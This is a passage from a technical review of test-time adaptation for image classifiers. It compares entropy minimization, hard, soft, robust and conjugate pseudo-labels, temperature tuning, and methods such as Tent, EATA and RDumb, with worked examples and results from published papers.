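The two averages can also be equal when the model is not calibrated, because overconfidence on some inputs can offset underconfidence on others. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) call this equality entropy calibration and measure error by the absolute difference between the two averages. They compute the entropy on text that a language model generates and the loss on text that people wrote.

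### Equal losses can have different gradients

Even if the identity holds exactly before adaptation, minimizing entropy may not reduce the true loss. For a group of inputs with the same prediction, the gradient of the average cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p - C$, which is zero under calibration. The entropy gradient is usually not zero, and descending it makes the predictions more confident.

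Suppose an update changes the 100 predictions from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.95, 0.05), but still only 90 of the images belong to the first class. Entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.199, while the true loss rises to 0.346. If the update also changed which images receive this prediction, so that 95 out of every 100 belonged to the first class, the true loss would be 0.199 too. Lower entropy is therefore evidence of a lower true loss only if the model stays calibrated as it changes. In that case, the drop in entropy is a drop in refinement error, so the model has become better at telling the classes apart.

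The comparison with self-training on soft labels is also limited. If the procedure holds the conjugate pseudo-label fixed during the gradient step, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p - p = 0$, and the model does not change. The entropy gradient comes entirely from how the pseudo-label changes with the logits.

Calibration concerns the size of the loss at one moment, but adaptation depends on how the loss changes. This may help explain why, in the original Tent experiments, entropy tracked the unadapted model's loss much better than the change in entropy tracked the change in loss.

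### Why distribution shift breaks the identity

A model may be miscalibrated even on its source data. Berta and colleagues found that, as a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its calibration error and refinement error reached their minima at different times. Choosing the point with the lowest validation loss is therefore a compromise that leaves some calibration error. The over-parameterized training in step 1 of the derivation may make this worse. A network that fits every training label exactly gives each of those labels a probability near 1. If its predictions on new examples are equally confident and some are wrong, it is overconfident.

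Under a shift, the class frequencies among inputs that receive the same prediction can change. If only 60 of the 100 images with the prediction (0.9, 0.1) now belong to the first class, the average loss rises to 0.984, of which 0.311 is calibration error and 0.673 is refinement error. The entropy is still 0.325, because it depends only on the predictions.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) ran a large benchmark of methods for estimating uncertainty under distribution shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new hospital scanners and new geographic locations. Methods that improved calibration on the shifted data often worsened it on data like the training set. Calibration therefore depends partly on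 the match between a model and a dataset, and good calibration on the source doesn't guarantee good calibration on the target.

They also tested a training method that rewards high entropy, the reverse of what Tent does. Without any correction after training, the best-calibrated models under shift were usually those trained with both this reward and label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain. For networks trained from scratch, this combination had the lowest calibration error on seven of the eight datasets, and on two of them the error was half that of ordinary cross-entropy training. Roschewitz and colleagues did not adapt these models at test time, so their experiments cannot show whether better calibration at the start makes entropy minimization more reliable.

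Adaptation can then move the model further from calibration. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* reports that Tent tripled the calibration error of a model adapting to Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, and that this error rose steadily during the updates. Yet Tent usually lowers classification error on this benchmark, so entropy minimization can correct misclassifications even as the identity becomes less accurate.

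The conjugate derivation gives entropy at a temperature of 1, so it does not explain why the formula fitted to the loss network has a different temperature. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature may help by making predictions less confident, which would keep the updates from going too far, but they leave this for future work.

### Is entropy the optimal loss?

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) credits Goyal and colleagues with a theoretical proof that the conjugate approach recovers the optimal adaptation loss for models trained with cross-entropy. They make a weaker claim themselves, writing that the meta-learning result "hints at some kind of optimality" but does not settle which adaptation loss is optimal or why. They describe the main approximation as informal when they derive it, although their conclusion refers to it as proved, and they do not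 bound its error after a shift.

Wang and Wibisono took up the question of why gradient descent on conjugate pseudo-labels works. Their two Gaussian classes are centered at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and the best linear classifier has a weight vector parallel to $\mu$. With the squared loss and conjugate pseudo-labels, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the ratio between the useful part of the weight vector (along $\mu$) and the rest by

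$$1 + \frac{\eta\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{1+\eta\sigma^2}$$

If $\lVert\mu\rVert$ and $\sigma$ are both 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the ratio grows by 9% per step and doubles about every eight steps.

Hard pseudo-labels pull every score toward −1 or +1, so the useful part stops growing. Wang and Wibisono prove that without noise and with a small enough step size, the useful part ends up at $1/\lVert\mu\rVert$ and the rest never changes, so the weight vector never becomes parallel to $\mu$. But without noise every input is exactly $\mu$ or $-\mu$, and any weight vector with a positive useful part classifies both correctly. The difference in direction that they prove may therefore not affect accuracy, though their simulations also favored conjugate pseudo-labels.

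For the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes, the theory shows even less difference between the two kinds of label. Without noise and from a good enough starting point, both kinds make the ratio grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Conjugate pseudo-labels again did better in simulations. Wang and Wibisono leave the analysis of more than two classes open.

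Goyal and colleagues also say it is an open problem to identify which real-world shifts self-training can help with. Their derivation alone is not enough to determine this, because the conjugate loss depends only on the logits, not on whether the predictions are correct.

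## How does entropy compare with hard and soft pseudo-labels?

Entropy minimization, hard pseudo-labels and soft pseudo-labels all train a model on its own predictions. With two classes, entropy and hard labels push each logit in the same direction, toward the class that already has the higher predicted probability. They differ in how the strength of the push depends on the prediction's confidence. Because the model uses the same weights for every input, this difference can determine which predictions change.

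### How strongly each prediction pushes

Let $u$ be the logit and $p = \sigma(|u|)$ the probability of the top class. The hard-label loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to $u$ has magnitude $1-p$. The entropy gradient has magnitude $|u|\,p(1-p)$, which is the hard-label gradient multiplied by $|u|\,p$.

| Size of logit | Top probability | Hard-label push | Entropy push |
|---|---|---|---|
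| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.378 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.269 | 0.197 |
| 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.177 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.033 |

Near the decision boundary, the entropy gradient is close to zero, while the hard-label gradient is at its largest and abruptly reverses direction when $u$ changes sign. The two gradients are equal at a probability of about 0.78. If uncertain predictions are wrong more often, as they were in the original Tent experiments, hard labels give the most weight to the least reliable labels.

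In the six-point example, entropy minimization moved the boundary $b$ from 0 to 0.38 and corrected the mistake at 0.2. Hard labels don't correct it, because they make the misclassified point push $b$ to the left with a strength of 0.80. The positives add 0.05 to the left, while the two correctly classified negatives push $b$ to the right with a strength of 0.78. With small steps, $b$ settles at about −0.035 and the point stays misclassified.

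Methods that use hard labels often ignore predictions below a confidence threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.7 removes only the misclassified point, and the first step of size 1 takes $b$ to 0.72, which corrects the mistake. A threshold of 0.9 also removes the two negatives that had moved $b$ to the right, so $b$ moves left.

### Why a soft label must differ from the prediction

A soft label held fixed at the model's current prediction gives no gradient. To get one, a method must differentiate through the label (as entropy minimization does), sharpen the label, or take it from another model.

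Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, describe these options with one formula. A "teacher" network supplies the label and a "student" network learns from it, each with its own temperature:

$$\ell = -\sum_j \sigma_j\!\left(\frac{h^t}{\tau_t}\right)\log \sigma_j\!\left(\frac{h^s}{\tau_s}\right)$$

Here $h^t$ and $h^s$ are the teacher's and student's logits, $\tau_t$ and $\tau_s$ are their temperatures, and $\sigma_j$ is the softmax probability of class $j$. As $\tau_t$ approaches zero, the soft label becomes a hard one. With two classes and identical networks, a descent step with the label held fixed changes the logit in proportion to

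$$\frac{1}{\tau_s}\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{u}{\tau_t}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{u}{\tau_s}\right)\right]$$

If the teacher and student both have a temperature of 1, the soft label equals the prediction, so the gradient is zero. If the teacher's temperature is lowered to 0.5, a prediction of 0.82 gets a label of 0.96, and training makes the prediction more confident. If the teacher's temperature is higher than the student's, the label is less confident than the prediction, and training shrinks the logit toward zero.

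Differentiating through the label changes the condition. Near $u=0$, the loss is approximately

$$\log 2 + \frac{u^2}{8\tau_s^2} - \frac{u^2}{4\tau_s\tau_t}$$

The logit moves away from zero if the last term is larger than the one before it, which requires $\tau_s > \tau_t/2$. Ordinary entropy minimization meets this condition because both temperatures are 1. For a linear model with two data points, Rusak and colleagues prove that logits do not shrink to zero if $\tau_s > \tau_t/2$, or if $\tau_s > \tau_t$ when the label is fixed. Their experiments on CIFAR-10-C roughly matched these limits.

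This kind of stability keeps predictions from all becoming 50–50, but it does not prevent the model from assigning every input to the same class. In practice, both entropy minimization and the pseudo-label method that Rusak and colleagues recommend failed when run for too many epochs.

The researchers also tested soft labels from a teacher that they updated once per epoch. They measured mean corruption error on ImageNet-C. This metric divides a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the ratios. On the four corruptions reserved for tuning, a ResNet-50 scored 69.5% without adaptation, 60.1% with soft labels, 53.8% with hard labels, and 50.0% with entropy minimization. New normalization statistics may explain much of the improvement from soft labels, because the soft-label gradient is zero whenever the teacher and student agree.

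Soft labels can work better with a suitable teacher. Earlier work had found that DINO, a training method that uses soft labels, was unstable when the teacher's temperature was too high. When Rusak and colleagues used DINO to adapt a vision transformer, the model's mean corruption error on the test corruptions fell from 62.3% to 43.5%.

### Giving doubtful labels less weight

Rusak and colleagues recommend "robust pseudo-labeling", which keeps hard labels but replaces cross-entropy with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong ones:

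$$\ell_q = \frac{1-p_i^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0<q\le 1$$

Here $p_i$ is the student's probability for the class that the teacher chose. As $q$ approaches zero, the loss becomes hard-label cross-entropy, $-\log p_i$. At $q=1$ it is $1-p_i$, which researchers had already found to tolerate label noise. A wrong label can add at most $1/q$ to the loss, whereas the amount it can add to cross-entropy has no upper limit.

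The gradient with respect to the chosen class's logit has magnitude $p_i^{\,q}(1-p_i)$. This is the hard-label gradient magnitude multiplied by $p_i^{\,q}$, so less confident labels get less weight. The table compares this method with entropy minimization. The ImageNet-C rows give mean corruption error and the other rows give ordinary error, both in percent.

| Target data | Model | Unadapted | Robust labels | Entropy |
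|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| ImageNet-C | EfficientNet-L2 | 28.3 | 22.0 | 23.0 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | ResNet-50 | 63.8 | 54.1 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | EfficientNet-L2 | 23.5 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | WideResNet-28 | 26.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C | WideResNet-40, trained on altered images | 11.2 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| STL-10 | WideResNet-26, trained on CIFAR-10 and unlabeled STL-10 | 28.7 | 22.9 | 21.8 |

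Robust labels generally did better on the ImageNet datasets, and entropy did better on the small ones. The number of classes may explain part of this, although Rusak and colleagues did not test it. With two classes, the top probability is at least 0.5, so with $q=0.8$ the factor $p^q$ is never below 0.57. With 1,000 classes, the top probability could be as low as 0.05. If the rest is spread evenly, the push on the top logit is 0.95 for an ordinary hard label, 0.19 for entropy and 0.09 for a robust label. Robust labels therefore reduce the push from very uncertain predictions most when there are many classes.

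This weighting made the confidence threshold unnecessary. On the tuning corruptions, ordinary hard labels worked best with a threshold of 0.5, which lowered their score from 53.8% to 51.9%. Robust labels worked best with no threshold, scoring 49.7%. Updating the teacher after every step lowered that score to 49.2%, while never updating it gave 54.0%, so updating the teacher mattered more than the threshold.

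The choice between the two losses mattered less than adaptation itself, and sometimes less than tuning. Tent had an error of 53.5% on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50. Rusak and colleagues reduced the error of entropy minimization by 1.9 points, to 51.6%, by tuning the learning rate and number of epochs. Switching to robust pseudo-labels reduced it by only another 1.1 points.

Adapting to the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet from 74.2% to 69.8% with robust labels and to 68.0% with entropy. Both methods also worsened calibration. Rusak and colleagues report that average calibration error rose from 2.3% to 10.6% for both, but the two rows of figures are identical throughout, which looks like a copying error.

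Neither loss guarantees an improvement on a harder shift. On infographics, self-learning raised EfficientNet-L2's error from 77.9% to 94.3%. Rusak and colleagues suggest that the pseudo-labels were poor because the initial error was so high. That can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary ResNet-50 started with an even higher error of 89.6% and improved to 85.1%. The ResNet-50 often mislabeled infographics as "website" and clip art as "comic book", identifying the style of the image instead of the object in it.

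Another approach is to train on complementary labels, which are classes that an image probably does not show. In an example from *Rethinking Precision of Pseudo Label* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a model classifying a facial expression gives "sad" a probability of 0.6 and four other expressions a combined probability of 0.18. If these probabilities are accurate, "sad" is correct 60% of the time, and ruling out the other four is correct 82% of the time. Ruling out those four is less informative, however, because it leaves more than one possible expression. When Han and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with known complementary labels, its accuracy was 64.9% with four excluded classes per image and 78.4% with eight, compared with 81.7% with ordinary labels.

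### What tuning the temperature changes

Goyal and colleagues compared the losses again with and without a tuned temperature, starting with models trained with cross-entropy. They also tested MEMO, which averages a model's predictions over several altered versions of an image and minimizes the entropy of the average. The table gives error rates in percent after one pass over the target data.

| Dataset | Temperature | Hard labels | Robust labels | MEMO | Entropy |
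|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 1 | 13.95 | 13.97 | 12.60 | 13.07 |
| CIFAR-10-C | tuned | 13.95 | 12.85 | 12.51 | 12.51 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 1 | 45.22 | 39.80 | 38.52 | 41.15 |
| CIFAR-100-C | tuned | 45.22 | 36.37 | 37.38 | 36.10 |
| ImageNet-C | 1 | 45.43 | 45.68 | 48.91 | 45.82 |
| ImageNet-C | tuned | 45.43 | 45.61 | 48.91 | 45.36 |

At a temperature of 1, at least one other method beats entropy minimization on each dataset. When the temperature is tuned, entropy minimization is the best or joint best on all three. Most of the reported advantages over it therefore seem to come from comparing other methods with untuned entropy minimization.

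However, the tuned results do not show that entropy is much better than the alternatives. On CIFAR-100-C, tuning lowers entropy's error by about 5 points and that of robust labels by 3.4, which leaves robust labels only 0.3 points behind. On ImageNet-C, hard labels and tuned entropy differ by less than 0.1 points. These results also do not directly contradict Rusak and colleagues, who adapted most of their models for several epochs and tuned other settings.

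Dividing the logits by $T$ changes the magnitude of the entropy gradient to

$$\frac{|u|}{T^2}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{u}{T}\right)\left[1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{u}{T}\right)\right]$$

The peak moves from $|u|\approx1.54$ to $1.54\,T$, and its height is divided by $T$. At $T=2$, the strongest push is at an original probability of 0.96 instead of 0.82. The push at a logit of 0.5 falls from 0.118 to 0.031, while the push at a logit of 5 rises from 0.033 to 0.088. A higher temperature therefore shifts weight from uncertain predictions to confident ones, as well as lowering the peak.

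This can help or hurt, and in the six-point example it hurts. The model is confident about all three positives, and at $T=2$ they outweigh the two negatives that would have corrected the mistake. With a step size of 1, the first step moves $b$ to −0.26, and after three steps the model classifies every point as positive.

Goyal and colleagues chose the temperature, learning rate and optimizer using labeled images from the four validation corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, this search changed both the optimizer and the temperature for entropy minimization, so the improvement is not entirely due to temperature. On CIFAR-100-C, only the temperature changed, from 1 to 2, so the 5-point gain is much better evidence of temperature's effect.

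In practice, labeled examples of a similar shift may not exist. Goyal and colleagues had no validation set for the digit datasets, so they guessed a temperature of 2. For a cross-entropy model adapting from SVHN to MNIST, this lowered the error of entropy minimization from 14.41% to 9.26%. MEMO was 3.7 points better than entropy minimization at a temperature of 1, but 0.1 points worse at 2. The guess worked well, but it would have been difficult to know this without labels.

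### Models trained with other losses

For models trained with PolyLoss, the conjugate pseudo-label is no longer the softmax output, so more of the methods differ from one another. In the table, "soft labels" means using the softmax output as the label in PolyLoss, in place of the true label. The corruption results use tuned temperatures, and the last three rows use a temperature of 1.

| Target data | Hard labels | Robust labels | Entropy | Soft labels | Conjugate labels |
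|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 13.81 | 12.45 | 12.23 | 12.26 | 12.08 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40.47 | 39.80 | 38.23 | 37.04 | 36.83 |
| ImageNet-C | 45.44 | 46.27 | 45.50 | 44.45 | 44.01 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 20.21 | 19.73 | 14.28 | 16.54 | 10.73 |
| ImageNet-R | 58.52 | 59.46 | 58.25 | 56.62 | 55.63 |
| VisDA-C | 40.43 | 45.44 | 44.11 | 39.63 | 38.42 |

(For robust labels on ImageNet-C, the results that Goyal and colleagues list by severity average 49.3%, not 46.27%.)

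Conjugate labels had the lowest error on every dataset. On VisDA-C, even hard labels beat entropy by 3.7 points. This is good evidence that entropy is less suitable when the training loss is not cross-entropy.

The advantage over soft labels is less clear. On CIFAR-100-C, conjugate labels were 2.8 points better at a temperature of 1 but only 0.2 points better with a tuned temperature. Conjugate labels for PolyLoss are less confident than the softmax output, so they may partly have the same effect as a higher temperature. The large gains on the digit datasets could have a similar explanation, since Goyal and colleagues did not tune the temperature there.

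For models trained with squared loss, conjugate labels and entropy give similar errors. On CIFAR-10-C, the main text gives an error of 12.87% for conjugate labels, 13.24% for entropy and 31.81% for soft labels. The detailed results give the same error for entropy, but 12.99% for conjugate labels and 14.85% for soft labels. On CIFAR-100-C, the error was 43.39% for conjugate labels, 43.55% for entropy at a temperature of 1 and 43.21% for entropy with a tuned temperature.

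Entropy minimization failed most clearly in the synthetic experiment with exponential loss, where it lowered accuracy under the largest of three shifts. Goyal and colleagues drew the class means around 0 for the source and around 1 for the target in each dimension, then moved the data 60%, 65% or 70% of the way from source to target. Under the two smaller shifts, the conjugate loss improved accuracy faster than hard labels or entropy did. Under the largest, hard labels did not help either. Real networks could behave differently, but the result shows that a mismatched loss can reduce accuracy as well as slow adaptation.

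### What gradient descent finds with two Gaussian classes

The theory of Wang and Wibisono helps explain how the label and the loss affect adaptation. In their model of two Gaussian classes centered at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, a linear classifier's error depends only on the angle $\theta$ between its weight vector $w$ and $\mu$:

$$\text{error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma}\cos\theta\right)$$

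Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance in every direction. A classifier that starts out better than random guessing has a starting angle below 90 degrees. In the simulations, the classifier starts with an error of 20% and the lowest possible error is 10%, so the starting angle is about 49 degrees.

With the simulation's values and a step size of 0.1, conjugate labels under squared loss increase the ratio of the useful part of $w$ (along $\mu$) to the rest by about 9.4% per step. Assuming unlimited unlabeled data, the error would fall from 20% to below 10.5% in 19 steps.

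The proof that hard labels under squared loss can leave $w$ at an angle to $\mu$ covers only data without noise. Such data varies only along $\mu$, so gradient descent never changes the part of $w$ perpendicular to $\mu$. Very large steps can also make the classifier alternate between better and worse than guessing.

The failure to reach the best direction disappears if there is any noise, at least with unlimited data and small steps. Let $m = (\lVert\mu\rVert/\sigma)\cos\theta$, and let $\varphi$ be the normal density. If gradient descent stopped at a weight vector that was better than guessing but not parallel to $\mu$, setting the gradient to zero would require

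$$m = \frac{2\Phi(m)-1}{2\varphi(m)}$$

The right side is larger than $m$ for every positive $m$, so no such stopping point exists. The proof that assumes no noise is therefore weak evidence that hard labels fail on realistic data, even in this simple model.

For the logistic and exponential losses, the ratio is only guaranteed to grow logarithmically with either kind of label, because the gradient shrinks almost exponentially as the model becomes more confident. Doubling the ratio can therefore require squaring the number of steps. The proof for entropy minimization, which is logistic loss with conjugate labels, also requires the initial model to give the correct class a probability of at least about 0.73 at the class center, whereas the proof for hard labels only requires a probability above 0.5.

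These rates are again for data without noise, so they do not measure how fast the error falls. Entropy's push is $|u|\,p$ times that of a hard label, a factor of about 5 at a logit of 5, so entropy should keep moving the model faster than hard labels do once the model is confident. This agrees with the simulations that favored conjugate labels, in which Wang and Wibisono chose the best of 11 step sizes for each method.

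The exponential rate for squared loss has a simple explanation. The conjugate loss is $-\tfrac12(w\cdot x)^2$, so with unlimited data each descent step is

$$w_{\text{new}} = (I + \eta M)\,w, \qquad M = \mathbb E[xx^\top] = \sigma^2 I + \mu\mu^\top$$

Repeating this step is power iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the direction in which a matrix stretches vectors most. For $M$, this is the direction with the largest second moment, the average squared value of the inputs along it. In this model, the second moment is $\sigma^2+\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ along $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ in every perpendicular direction, so power iteration finds the direction of $\mu$. The initial classifier determines only which end of that direction counts as positive.

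The same updates make the classifier worse if a feature unrelated to the classes varies more than the feature that separates them. Suppose the class centers are at +1 and −1 along the first of two axes, with variance 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The second moments are then 2 and 4. The classifier $w=(1, 0.1)$ starts with an error of 16%, very close to the best possible. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the first weight by 1.2 and the second by 1.4, so the error rises to 33% after 15 steps and 48% after 30.

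## What happens inside an image classifier as entropy falls?

In the theory of two Gaussian classes, each input's features stay fixed and only the classifier's weights change. When Tent adapts a network such as ResNet-50, however, the final layer stays fixed and the embeddings it receives change. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press and colleagues first tested whether adaptation depends on the images that the model already classifies correctly, then measured how the embeddings move.

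### Adapting only on mistakes

For this test, Press and colleagues split ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at level 3 into an adaptation set and a held-out set. They then made seven reduced copies of the adaptation set. The first kept only the images that the model misclassified. The other six left out every image whose correct class was among the model's 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 most probable classes, respectively. They ran Tent on each copy for 1,000 steps and tracked accuracy on the held-out images.

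Held-out accuracy rose by 12.38 points with the full set and by 10.50 points, 85% as much, with only the misclassified images. It still rose by 7.88 points when the set excluded every image whose correct class was among the top ten predictions.

These gains almost certainly don't include the effect of new normalization statistics. The correctly classified images made up 45% of the set, so the model must have started at about 45% accuracy. But Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, report only 27.6% for an unadapted ResNet-50 on the same noise at the same level. Press and colleagues had most likely already switched to new statistics when they sorted the images. The final accuracy also fits this explanation. Adding 12.38 points to 45% gives about 57%, close to the 54.7% that Niu and colleagues measured for Tent, whereas adding them to 27.6%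 would give only 40%.

The 10.50 points are therefore probably due to the entropy updates alone, which makes the result more impressive. However, the model was already fairly good. It was wrong about every image in the reduced set, but right about 45% of images of the same kind, and its weights still contained that ability. Because all images share the same weights, updates computed from wrong predictions can evidently improve such a model. The experiment did not test a model that is wrong about nearly every target image.

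### Do very uncertain images hurt?

The correctly classified images had an average entropy of 1.85 nats, against 2.84 for the whole set, so removing them also removed many of the confident predictions. The remaining images averaged about 3.65 nats. Press and colleagues also removed images by entropy instead of correctness, and found that leaving out many low-entropy images had little effect on the gain.

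This seems to contradict an earlier finding by Niu and colleagues. They sorted images with the same type and level of noise by entropy, ran Tent on only the most or least confident ones, and tested the result on all of them. Low-entropy images contributed more to the improvement, and adding those with very high entropy could reduce accuracy. Niu and colleagues suggest that gradients from very uncertain predictions are unreliable.

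Their method, EATA, therefore skips uncertain images. It gives an image with entropy $H$ the weight

$$S = \begin{cases} e^{E_0 - H} & \text{if } H < E_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $E_0$ is 0.4 times the maximum entropy, or 2.76 nats for 1,000 classes. On level 3 Gaussian noise, this lowered the error from Tent's 45.3% to 43.0%, using 76% of the images for updates. At level 5 it lowered the error from 71.6% to 65.7%, using 53% of them.

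The two sets of measurements are compatible. The average image in Press and colleagues' misclassified set had entropy above EATA's threshold, yet adapting on that set produced most of the usual gain, so high entropy alone doesn't make an image harmful. Niu and colleagues found that images with extremely high entropy did harm, but only when more useful images were available. EATA also performed worse when they set the threshold below 0.4 times the maximum entropy, which they attribute to discarding too many useful images.

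Press and colleagues conclude that an individual image's entropy and correctness may matter less than researchers had thought. But the gain fell by more than a third when they removed images whose correct class was among the model's top ten predictions, so the choice of images clearly affects how much the model improves.

Part of the improvement from EATA's filter may come from its weights, which strengthen the updates from confident images. An image with an entropy of 1.85 gets a weight of 2.5, and one with an entropy near zero gets almost 16. The improvement therefore doesn't cleanly measure the harm from uncertain images either. The experiment with sorted images is better evidence because it used ordinary Tent, without these weights.

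Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) present a successor to EATA in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. They show the same sorted-image results again, so their paper is not an independent replication. The new topic is overconfidence. Averaged over the level 5 corruptions, a ResNet-50 was 33.7% accurate with new statistics alone, 43.1% with Tent and 48.4% with EATA. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, also rose, from 2.7% with new statistics alone to 8.5% with Tent and 14.3% with EATA. (Tent started afresh for each corruption and EATA did not, so their results are not strictly comparable.) Selecting reliable images can therefore improve accuracy without making the model's confidence reliable.

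Some later methods keep uncertain images rather than discarding them. *SPARNet* (2025), for example, trains on them with a self-supervised loss instead of entropy.

### Tighter clusters, then drift

Press and colleagues propose that entropy minimization works by clustering, pulling the embeddings of similar images together and pushing the resulting groups apart. Similarity between images could therefore guide adaptation even when the predictions are wrong.

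They used two measures to test this. The first is the Silhouette score, which measures how distinct the clusters are. For one embedding, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score for a dataset is the average over all embeddings. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 5, the score is 0.6. If the cluster tightens until $a$ is 1, it rises to 0.8.

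The second measure, which Press and colleagues call Shift distance, compares these clusters with the positions where the network normally places each class. They computed each class's center as the average embedding of its clean ImageNet validation images, which stood in for the training data. They then paired each cluster with one class center so that the average distance between pairs was as small as possible, and used that average as the Shift distance.

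Many ImageNet classes look alike, so they used a standard set of 16 broader classes, which covers about a fifth of the images, and looked for 16 clusters. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on each condition of ImageNet-C and two similar benchmarks. They divided each run at the step with the highest accuracy, which varied by dataset.

| | Up to peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
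| Silhouette score | rises in nearly all cases | rises in nearly all cases |
| Shift distance | changes little, sometimes falls | grows |
| Strongest reported correlation with the change in accuracy | 0.70, for Silhouette score | −0.79, for Shift distance |

In both phases, clusters become more distinct in more than 98% of cases. Before the peak, datasets with larger increases in Silhouette score tend to gain more accuracy. After the peak, the datasets whose clusters drift furthest from the class centers tend to lose the most accuracy.

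An invented example shows why tightening can help at first and do damage later. Suppose the embeddings lie on a line and the final layer classifies negative values as "cat" and positive ones as "dog". Three cats have embeddings at −3, −2 and 0.5, so the model misclassifies the last one. If adaptation halves each embedding's distance from their average of −1.5, the embeddings move to −2.25, −1.75 and −0.5, and the model classifies all three correctly.

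If the whole cluster drifts 2 units to the right, to −0.25, 0.25 and 1.5, the model misclassifies two of the three cats. Halving each cat's distance from the center again moves them to 0.125, 0.375 and 1, where the model misclassifies all three. If the dogs also drift 2 units to the right, the distances between the embeddings don't change, so the drift doesn't affect the Silhouette score. But the boundary stays at 0, so a tight cluster helps only if its center is still on the correct side.

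Press and colleagues compare this process to expectation-maximization, a standard clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and adjusting the clusters to fit their points. Ordinary expectation-maximization keeps the points fixed, whereas entropy minimization also moves the embeddings. In a small simulation with movable points, good initial centers led to the correct clusters. With shifted initial centers, the points first formed good clusters but later formed clusters that mixed the classes. The comparison is a useful intuition, but it does not prove that a deep network must behave this way.

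The measurements leave some room for other explanations. Neither measure uses the labels of the target images, so a compact group of cats near the "dog" center would score well on both. Shift distance also grows if all the embeddings become longer, which need not change any predictions. Press and colleagues used accuracy to define the phases, so accuracy rises in one and falls in the other by definition. The main evidence is that clustering kept improving while accuracy fell, and that accuracy fell as the embeddings moved away from the class centers. This is good evidence against treating distinct clusters as a sign of success, but the correlation alone cannot establish that drift causes the errors.

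### What happens over millions of images

The second phase matters most for a model that keeps adapting for a long time. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built the Continuously Changing Corruptions benchmark to test long-term adaptation. Every image has two corruptions, and over successive images one gradually fades out while the other grows stronger. They chose the severities to keep an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy roughly constant at 34%, 17% or 2%, so a long-term decline can't be due to the images getting harder. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test, which presents the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions one after another at severity level 5.

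The table gives average accuracy over a run, in percent. ETA is EATA without the penalty for changing important weights. It still skips high-entropy images and images whose predictions resemble the recent average.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
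| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| ETA with resets | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On the easy runs, Tent is almost 39 points less accurate than new statistics alone. The statistics are recomputed from each batch, so they cannot accumulate damage, but the entropy updates can. ETA looks stable on the shorter test but fails on the medium and hard runs, so skipping uncertain images is evidently not enough to prevent the decline. EATA's weight penalty works much better, which fits the idea that a model should stay close to its starting point.

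The penalty is not reliable for every network, though. With a vision transformer on the medium runs, EATA reached 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, and a stronger penalty did not help.

The method in the last row, which Press and colleagues named RDumb, runs ETA and restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. On single corruptions, ETA reached its highest accuracy after about 200 steps, or 12,500 images, and then declined more slowly than it had improved. The model therefore recovers quickly from a reset and loses little by continuing for some time after the peak. The interval also does not need to be chosen precisely. On the tuning corruptions, accuracy was 42.1% when resetting every 125 steps, 46.7% every 1,000 steps, and 46.4% every 2,000 steps.

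ETA's accuracy also declined on a single corruption, so changing corruptions cannot be the only cause. The 2023 paper presents a small theoretical model with one normalization layer and one linear layer. Depending on the noise in the data, it either settles at high accuracy or improves briefly and then fails. In this model, the weights keep growing as entropy falls. The weights of a real network also grew, but the sharp increase came only after accuracy had collapsed, so it would be useless as an early warning.

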